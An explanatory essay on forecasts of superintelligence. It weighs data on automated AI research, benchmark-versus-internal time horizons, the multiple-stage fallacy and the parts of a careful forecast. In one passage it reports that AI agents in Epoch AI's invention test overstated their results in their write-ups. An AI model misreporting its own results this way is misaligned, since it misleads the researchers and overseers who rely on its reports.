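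OpenAI had announced in September, in an earlier report with the same main title, that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

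OpenAI also asked its researchers about the agents' ideas. According to the Rundown, interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and said that the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed had come from people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

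Other companies' figures are harder to compare. Tadepalli finds that Google's results on automating research, published with its Gemini 4 models, are closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is an easier standard than finishing it unaided. The estimate also weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

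### A test of invention

A SAR would have to invent methods as well as carry out instructions. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested this by asking agents for a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, makes a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results.

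The outcome of this task is easy to check, because a technique either raises a model's score or doesn't. The agents struggled to find ideas worth testing when each test took a lot of time and compute. If that is typical, what AI can do depends on how much time and compute a check takes, as well as on whether a check exists. An agent working on a mathematical proof can try thousands of steps in Lean in the time it takes to train one small model.

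However, the test covers only one invention, which human researchers had already made. Many human teams also spend thousands of dollars on ideas that fail, but their papers aren't chosen as the standard. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same budget and ask them for a new technique of equal value. Still, the result suggests that the models available in early October were not close to a SAR, which has to beat the best researchers, not just the average team.

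### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam used OpenAI's and Google's data to examine how well benchmarks predict performance on real work, comparing the 80% time horizon implied by benchmarks with the one each company found in its own work. Naam then did the same for the forecast in *AI 2027*.

| Source of the predicted 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
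| ECI scores of the matching models | 33 | 41 |
| The *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI score of the best model on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The prediction in the bottom row is that an agent can complete 26.7 hours of work, or about three working days, four times out of five. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

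If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, forecasts based on benchmarks would be only a few years early. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months if horizons double every four months and about three years if they double every seven. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

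OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check on this. The calculation below fits METR's S-shaped curve to the two groups of tasks, assuming typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At 50% success, the internal horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's recent trend of four, but at 80% it hardly grew. The 80% figures are less certain because they concern tasks much shorter than those in either group, though October's figure is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. Naam's result therefore depends a good deal on the choice of 80%, which is reasonable for anyone who wants to leave an agent alone with something important. The agents did get much better at long tasks, so the slow growth at 80% mainly reflects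 a lack of reliability.

Agents that complete a third of day-long tasks but fail one in five 15-minute tasks are failing for reasons that have little to do with task length. Naam's essay considers the objection that some of the tasks were impossible, which would explain this pattern. METR mostly uses tasks that people have completed, whereas a researcher in a hurry may ask for an analysis of data that no longer exists, or leave out information the agent needs. If more than 20% of tasks at every length are like that, no agent can reach 80% success at any length.

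If a third of the tasks in both of OpenAI's groups were impossible in both March and October, the agents' success rates on the remaining tasks would be 1.5 times as high. The same curve would then give a 50% horizon of 1.6 hours in March and 6.2 hours in October, which is a doubling every three and a half months, slightly faster than METR's trend. The one-third figure is invented and may be much too high. It must be too high for short tasks, because OpenAI found an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, and agents could not complete 80% of tasks if a third were impossible. Still, a modest number of impossible tasks could hide rapid progress. Ruling this out would require measuring how often human researchers finish the same tasks without asking anyone for help.

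Another objection is that Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic may be far ahead. METR's assessment of Anthropic partly supports this. But to close the gap, Anthropic's agents would need to be reliable on tasks about 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents can handle. The two companies' public models do not differ that much, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. More detail from Anthropic would settle the matter, and Naam criticises the company for releasing less than OpenAI does.

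The last objection is that the ECI is a poor basis for the comparison. Naam has to convert ECI scores into time horizons, which adds error, and the horizons are imprecise for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few of METR's tasks are long enough to separate strong models. If Naam's benchmark horizons were too high by a factor of 2.3, the ratio of 12 to 5.3, his ratio of 33 would fall to about 15, and most of the gap would still be unexplained.

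The gap most weakens forecasts that take their dates directly from METR's trend, as the original *AI 2027* model largely did. Lifland and colleagues now rely more on uplift, which does not require agents to finish tasks alone. An agent that fails half the time can still make a researcher faster if she can recognise its failures quickly.

### From AI research to everything else

Even if a company builds a SAR in 2027, that system may not be top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which would also have to outperform the best lawyers, diplomats and doctors at the cognitive part of their work. Tadepalli points out that AI Futures Project's model treats TED-AI as one more milestone in AI research, so any sign of faster AI research also moves the forecast date for TED-AI earlier. METR's assessment of Anthropic did not test that assumption. Tadepalli finds it plausible that "fuzzy" tasks will hold AI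 back, but has not thought about the question enough to take a side.

Cunningham and colleagues express the doubt in terms of elasticities. They say better algorithms may improve narrow abilities, such as finding better algorithms, much more than the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. In an invented example, the elasticity with respect to algorithmic efficiency is 0.5 for narrow ability and 0.1 for broad ability. If automated researchers make algorithms a hundred times as efficient, narrow ability rises tenfold (100^0.5) and broad ability by only 58% (100^0.1 is 1.58). AI research could then speed up dramatically while everyone else noticed a moderate improvement. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI's abilities might be too narrow even for AI research, if it became excellent at some kinds of optimisation but not others.

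Those who expect TED-AI to follow quickly can answer that learning from scarce feedback is itself a problem in AI research. A trainee lawyer becomes good at the job in a few years, with no automatic grader and far less reading than a language model does, so some method of learning this way must exist. A SAR would by definition be better than any human at looking for that method. Copies of one system can also share what they learn. If 10,000 copies each did a job for a week, they would have about 190 years of experience between them.

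Pooling experience works well when the result of a decision is visible within a week. It doesn't shorten the wait for drug side effects that take two years to appear, or for the consequences of a treaty. But human experts have to wait too, and TED-AI only has to outperform them. A system that had learned all it could from every published drug trial might do that without a new trial. That argument is weaker for knowledge that experts never write down, like an experienced negotiator's sense of when the other side is bluffing. To acquire it, a system might need access to thousands of real negotiations, and the participants might refuse.

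The forecast depends heavily on how strongly someone holds these doubts. If a forecaster gives a SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027, and thinks TED-AI would then have a 25% chance of following before the year's end, her chance of TED-AI before 2028 is 15% (0.6 × 0.25). Lifland and colleagues' range for the same event is 35–65%, and she can disagree with them by that much while accepting everything METR found at Anthropic.

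### Slow adoption is a different reason for delay

Some people expect AI to change the world slowly, however capable it becomes. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate steps, and they argue that large economic effects will take at least decades because people, organisations and laws change slowly. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

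This claim is mainly about deployment, so by itself it is no reason to expect superintelligence to arrive later. Cunningham and colleagues also separate what AI can do from whether companies use it. They define AI research as "automatable" once AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at equal cost, even though companies might still employ people for the work because of regulation or habits that are slow to change.

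If few law firms use AI, the delay may be because it gives bad advice or because partners distrust it, and usage figures don't show which. Slow adoption can hardly explain OpenAI's data, however. By October 2026, the company's agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. When those agents fail to finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they are given, the cause is the agents or the tasks, not reluctance to use them.

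Adoption affects ability in fields where AI has to learn on the job. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. Developers could put more of them on the road only as fast as safety allowed, so the driving data that would have made them safer also came in slowly, and the process took about two decades. If medicine or diplomacy works the same way, institutions that keep AI out will also delay the date when it surpasses their experts. AI research is the field least exposed to this delay, because the companies that build the systems also decide whether to use them.

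## What would a careful forecast contain?

After putting a probability on each precondition, a forecaster usually multiplies the probabilities together. The method is sound, but it magnifies mistakes, so careless use can make superintelligence look nearly impossible or nearly certain.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

The best-known calculation of this kind is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in Open Philanthropy's contest for arguments about AI. The contest asked about AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which the paper calls "transformative AGI". This is a very high bar, since it excludes a superhuman AGI that costs too much to run and a cheap one with uneven abilities.

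Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten things that have to go right by 2043. They gave each a probability, assuming that everything above it in the list had gone right.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| A human's worth of AI work costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
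| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI does not itself cause a long delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| A pandemic does not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

None of the ten probabilities is extreme, but multiplying the five for the technical steps alone gives about 1%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought even 3% would be hard to justify.

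The reasoning behind the lowest figure is out of date. It relied on a 2023 estimate that running a human-equivalent AI cost about $1 million an hour, so the price had to fall 40,000-fold. In late 2026 Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on compute. At the estimated price, that would keep fewer than five such AIs running around the clock, yet it was enough to serve the company's customers and support its research. Present systems are not transformative AGI, so nobody knows what one would cost, but the estimate was far too high for the cognitive work that AI already does.

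The step about fast learning is partly out of date, because models now improve quickly in programming and mathematics by practising on problems that software can check. Doubt about fast learning still applies to jobs that AI has to learn from slow experience in the real world. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also pointed to simpler-looking problems that remained unsolved, including walking, simulating a worm, driving and radiology, although driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities.

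If the learning and cost steps are each set to 100% and the other eight estimates are left unchanged, the overall probability rises from 0.4% to 6%. Superintelligence, as a matter of cognitive ability, doesn't require robots, and dropping that step as well raises the probability to 10%. The result therefore depends heavily on a few inputs and on which milestone the forecaster has in mind.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

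Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, rejects this whole style of reasoning and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Two more stages at 50% would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him about 75%.

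The reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that Silver's 2% may have been reasonable in advance. The error was in the later stages. A candidate who had survived the first four was evidently stronger than Silver had thought, so his chances in the last two should have been much better than even. Yudkowsky adds that people who know to adjust for this still adjust too little, because it is hard to imagine being surprised four times and harder to work out what else one would then believe.

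He also complains that forecasters often leave out other ways of reaching the same result, and that they avoid probabilities close to 100%, so a long enough list of steps will make anything look unlikely. Ten steps at a cautious 80% each give a combined probability of 11%.

"Fallacy" is too strong a word, though. The chance that several things all happen is the product of their probabilities, if each probability assumes that the earlier things have happened. The worst case Yudkowsky cited was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional in the right way, and that he had left out other routes to success because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He also asked for more examples before anyone called the method a trap. A commenter who had made predictions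 for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, remembered its best forecasters using the method all the time.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection and used conditional probabilities throughout. Some of their numbers are still hard to accept as conditional probabilities. They gave chip and power production a 46% chance of growing enough, assuming that AI could already learn nearly any job and do it for less than $25 an hour. In that case, almost every employer would want more chips, investors would pay for them, and AI could help design the factories. Faster progress on one step can also make up for slower progress on another. If algorithms turn out to be a hundred times more efficient than expected, far fewer chips will be needed.

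The possible error is easy to calculate. Suppose one route to superintelligence needs five steps, each with a 70% chance of success, and another route that doesn't depend on those steps has a 30% chance of success.

| How the five steps are related | Chance by this route | Chance by either route |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17% | 42% |
| Each later step has a 90% chance once the earlier ones succeed | 46% | 62% |
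| All succeed or fail together | 70% | 79% |

Every row uses the same 70% for each step, yet the results range from 17% to 79%. Real preconditions probably fall somewhere between these extremes. AI that is good at research would help with several other steps, but it would not stop a government from banning further development.

The right-hand column is somewhat too high if the two routes share a precondition, such as a sufficient supply of chips.

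### Steps that nobody examined

The opposite mistake is to treat the probability of one step as the probability of the whole forecast. Suppose a writer reads METR's report on Anthropic, decides that AI has a 70% chance of taking over AI research by the end of 2027, and tells her readers that superintelligence has a 70% chance of arriving by then. She has assumed that four other preconditions are certain: that the gains feed back strongly enough, that chips and money don't run out, that AI's ability spreads to work without checkable answers, and that nobody stops the process. If each of those has an independent 70% chance, the right answer is 17%. Her forecast is then off by 53 points, as is that of a sceptic who multiplies the five probabilities when the steps will in fact either all happen or all fail.

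A system with many essential parts will often fail even if each part is reliable, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman observed in 1974 (quoted in fs.blog's *Mental Model*, an article on biases in judging combined events). If ten independent steps each have a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only 60%. People who plan projects tend to overlook this, which is one reason projects run late.

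An enthusiast can also inflate a forecast by listing routes instead of steps. If four independent routes each have a 25% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 68%, not the 100% obtained by adding them up. If they all depend on the same unsolved problem, the chance may be little more than 25%.

A forecaster can guard against both mistakes by imagining the steps happening one at a time. After each, she asks what she would now believe about the remaining steps and whether her estimates match. For example, she can ask whether she would still give the next step only even odds if AI had taken over AI research and was improving quickly. If she gave a step 100%, she can imagine learning in 2030 that it had failed and ask how she would explain that.

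### The parts of a careful forecast

A forecast that others can use and check needs six things:

- a milestone defined well enough that people could agree whether it had arrived;
- probabilities for a range of dates, including "much later" and "never";
- the preconditions, with the evidence for each;
- whatever the forecaster assumes, such as no deliberate slowdown;
- observations that would move the dates, named in advance;
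- a record of earlier forecasts, with scores.

Forecasters often give a milestone and some probabilities, but they are worse at saying in advance what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set triggers for reassessing their plans. They suggest, for example, that people who expect AGI late should revise their assumptions if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

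Those triggers are useful but would need tighter wording. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, which suggests that the 50% mark could be close. But people were still supervising that work, and observers could reasonably disagree about whether it counts as substantial automation. A high share also doesn't prove that research has sped up, because companies may need more automation just to keep progress at its old pace, as Sarma and colleagues note.

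They also warn against triggering policies automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and people disagreed at the time about what each one meant. A forecaster can hold herself to stricter rules than a government can, because she only has to change a number.

The AI Futures Project comes fairly close to this. In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo and colleagues listed what had moved their dates. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's horizons from 5.5 months to 4, which anyone can check against METR's data. He had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling time, the second change alone brings his date for an automated coder forward by about six months. That change would have been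 more convincing if he had said beforehand what a model would have to do for him to make it.

A forecast also needs testing by people who didn't make it. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to challenge the main assumptions of influential models, show how much the results change when the inputs do, and compare old predictions with events. titotal did much of this for the AI 2027 model as a volunteer, which is a fragile arrangement for work that governments may rely on. Sarma and colleagues suggest spreading the work among universities, charities and public bodies in several countries, so it doesn't depend on one funder.

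The testers should be independent of the companies whose progress they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues cite FrontierMath, the mathematics test that forecasters predicted well in 2025. OpenAI had paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. OpenAI may have earned the score honestly, but outsiders had relied on the test without knowing who had seen the answers.

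A forecast's conditions matter most to people who have to make decisions. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a policy would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to say how their dates would shift under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. For superintelligence, the obvious pair to publish is one forecast with a deliberate slowdown and one without.

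A forecast's score also needs an explanation of how it was calculated, because the method can change the result. When the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its scenario, it put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace by averaging over categories of prediction, and at 75% by averaging over individual predictions. The group chose the lower figure but published both. It also listed individual results. The best score on a standard programming test was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%, while OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.

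A list of past dates is worth publishing even before any of them can be scored. The AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo's median as about 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020, and 2030 in November 2020. The milestones vary, and the group inferred the two earliest figures from other probabilities he gave. Every later median it lists, up to January 2026, falls between 2027 and the end of 2030. The list shows that he made his largest change in 2020 and has not kept the date a fixed number of years ahead.

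### "Superintelligence will arrive in 2027"

People who make this claim usually rely, directly or indirectly, on the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues. The forecast has most of the six parts, but the claim leaves out nearly all of them. The claim gives no definition, and the word "will" implies a probability near 100%.

Here is what would have to hold for the claim to be true, on the evidence of early December 2026.

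| What has to hold | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up AI research | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Evidenced, though AI's share is a guess |
| AI can replace the best AI researchers during 2027 | Extrapolations, mostly to between mid-2027 and mid-2028 | Unknown |
| Faster research leads to still faster research | A rough estimate from September, below the threshold but rising | Unknown |
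| Chips, power and money last through 2027 | Sites and orders that already exist | Evidenced |
| Ability spreads to work without checkable answers | A conversion that the forecasters call very rough | Assumed |
| Nobody deliberately slows development | A stated condition | Assumed |
| AI goes from expert level to far beyond it before the year ends | Models of self-improvement | Unknown |

The evidence is strongest for the steps that have already happened, but even there it is narrow. 凤凰网 reports that the combined test score of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward, but most of the tests have clear goals and answers that people can verify. The score is therefore weak evidence about whether the models' ability extends to other work.

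Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is likely in 2027, but they do not forecast that superintelligence will arrive that year. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%. Superintelligence has to be far better than the top experts, so it can't be more likely than TED-AI to arrive by then.

Suppose someone takes the middle of their range, 50%. She adds a 10% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent TED-AI in 2027, and a 40% chance that superintelligence would follow TED-AI before the end of the year. Her probability for the claim is

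0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 18%.

The last two numbers are invented, and someone who expects a very fast intelligence explosion would raise the 40%. But a reader who trusts the forecasters could easily arrive at a probability closer to one in five than to certainty. An 18% chance of superintelligence within thirteen months would still be extremely important.

Forecasters have reason to be cautious in both directions. Progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario predicted, while the group's August 2026 model badly underestimated the speed-up that METR's report implied. Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Mowshowitz, who is less confident of a SAR in 2027, would be surprised, but not shocked, if even without a slowdown there were nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

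During 2027, the probability should fall if METR or another outsider finds that Anthropic's pace has dropped back, or that extra chips explain most of the speed-up. It should rise if AI starts to produce the main ideas behind new models, or if each gain in capability raises research productivity by more than 15%, the threshold Cunningham and colleagues calculated for self-sustaining acceleration.

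### "Superintelligence is decades away"

Someone who says this with confidence could cite a paper by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, which has several of the parts that the 2027 claim lacks. It defines its milestone, names ten preconditions and gives a probability for each. It also includes the chance of war, regulation and economic collapse, so its forecast is unconditional. One of the two had done well in forecasting tournaments, although success on short-range questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting twenty years ahead.

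But the paper forecasts transformative AGI, which is a different milestone from superintelligence. An AI that could outthink every scientist alive but cost $1,000 an hour would be a superintelligence, yet too expensive to count as transformative AGI. The 0.4% estimate could therefore be right even if superintelligence arrived in 2030. It also covers only the period to 2043, so it can't be used to judge whether transformative AGI should be expected in 2050 or 2150. The steps on cost and learning also need new numbers, for the reasons given above.

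A better argument for a late date is that present methods have a basic limit. Sarma and colleagues associate dates in the 2050s or later with the view that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, will hit such a limit and that someone will have to invent a replacement. In the strongest version of this view, present systems can't invent the replacement themselves.

The evidence for this view is mixed. In its favor, the agents that Epoch AI tested in October recovered at most 15% of the gain from a training method that people had recently invented. Sarma and colleagues say the view would gain support if performance on unfamiliar tasks stalled despite much larger training runs. But on ARC-AGI-3, which tests performance on such tasks, the best score on the standard setup rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months. Nobody knows whether such progress will extend to fields where feedback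 is slow or, if it doesn't, how long a replacement would take to find.

A sceptic who is unsure about these things can't consistently get down to 1%. Say she is 90% sure that present methods will never produce superintelligence, and 80% sure that nobody will find an adequate new method by 2043. Her chance of superintelligence by then could be as high as

10% + (90% × 20%) = 28%.

She can lower the probability by accounting for a possible slowdown or chip shortage. But to reach 1% based on her two doubts alone, she would have to be more than 99% sure of each. Most forecasters who expect AGI late are not that confident. Even the answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply roughly a 20% chance by the end of 2039.

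"Probably not before 2040" is much easier to defend than "decades away", and "possibly in 2027" is easier to defend than "in 2027".

### Before repeating a date

A writer who can't build a model can still find out what a date means, usually in the time it takes to read the original forecast. These questions catch most of the errors:

- What exactly is supposed to happen? "AGI", "an intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence" are different events, and a headline may have swapped one for another.
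- Is the year the forecaster's most likely one, her median, or the earliest she thinks possible? What probability does she give it?
- What does she assume? If the forecast holds only when nobody slows development, the condition belongs in the same sentence as the date.
- When did she make it, and has she changed it since? Kokotajlo's even odds on a SAR before 2029 were less than three months old when he replaced them.
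- Do other sources add anything? Five forecasters who all changed their dates because of METR's report are mostly one piece of evidence.
- Has she published the results of her earlier predictions, including the wrong ones?

If the original doesn't answer the first three, the writer should say so or leave the year out. Sarma and colleagues rate specific dates among the least reliable signals in the field, well below trends in computing power and investment.

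Writers who also give advice can use a test from Mowshowitz to make sure the advice doesn't need an exact date. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

Stating a forecast accurately takes only a few more words. The November forecast, for example, fits into one sentence: "The AI Futures Project thinks AI will probably be able to replace the best AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows its development, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at almost all mental work before 2028."
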